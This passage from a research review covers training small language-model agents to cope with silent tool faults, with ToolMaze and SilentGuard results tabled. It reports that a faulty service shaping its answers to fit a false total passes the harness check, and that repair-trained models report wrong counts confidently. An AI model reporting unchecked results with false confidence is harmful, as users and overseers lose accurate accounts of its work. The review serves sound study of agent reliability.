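Training nearly doubled the smallest model's success with explicit errors. Success with silent faults rose in five of the six comparisons but never reached 15%. Some of the gain probably came from better general tool use, since the two smaller models also improved on tasks without faults. ToolMaze's separate measure of recovery from silent faults rose in four comparisons and fell in two, so there is only weak evidence that the models learned to handle wrong results.

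The exception is the largest model with temporary silent faults. Its success rate almost doubled, and its recovery rate rose from 8.8% to 18.4%. The same model hardly improved with permanent silent faults. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their models still struggle with wrong results that come without an error message, and suggest the training may have lacked such cases.

Their tests with smaller training sets suggest that variety matters. The 4B model averaged 19.1% success with ToolMaze's faults when its training left out changes to the state of the environment, compared with 24.1% for a full mixture of the same size and 21.3% for the untrained model. A mixture half that size reached 22.8%. The sets also differed in their tasks and environments, so the kinds of change may not explain the whole difference.

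### Training on a failed check

Dip and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Phi-4-mini and Mistral-7B, to respond to SilentGuard's check. The harness ran the extra queries and showed the model a warning when the counts didn't add up. The training examples used a single fault, in which the catalogue ignored the last filter. Some versions learned to refuse an answer after a warning, and others learned to repair the count. A further version of Phi-4-mini used reinforcement learning. The first three columns of results give the share of wrong answers:

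| Model and training | Fault from training | Five new faults | Fault the check cannot expose | Correct with no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, none | 100% | 73.3% | 100% | 86.7% |
| Phi-4-mini, refuse | 0% | 6.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Phi-4-mini, repair | 0% | 45.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Phi-4-mini, reinforcement learning | 0% | 28.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, refuse | 0% | 8.7% | 100% | 100% |
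| Mistral-7B, repair | 0% | 42.0% | 100% | 100% |

The untrained Mistral-7B couldn't use the tools, so it gives no useful comparison.

Refusal carried over well to new faults, but only when the model saw the harness's check. In the fourth column, the faulty service adjusts its answers to fit a false total, so the check passes, and every trained model reported the wrong count every time. The models had learned to refuse when they saw a warning, but not to recognise a bad result without one. This may also be why training didn't make them reject correct results, since a clean run produced no warning.

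Repair carried over badly to new faults because a correction that works for one fault can give a wrong number for another. The trained models reported these wrong numbers confidently where they might otherwise have refused. When Dip and colleagues made the models' choice of words more random and retested them on two of the new faults, the repair versions were wrong 90.0% and 81.7% of the time, while the refusal versions stayed at 6.1% and 0.6%.

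A harness that can withhold a failed count provides much the same benefit without training. Training a model to heed a warning is more useful where the harness can only give advice. It would be even more useful to train an agent to choose and run the checks itself, as in the example episode, then test it on faults and tools it has never seen. Dip and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this, because the harness chose the queries and compared the results for the model.
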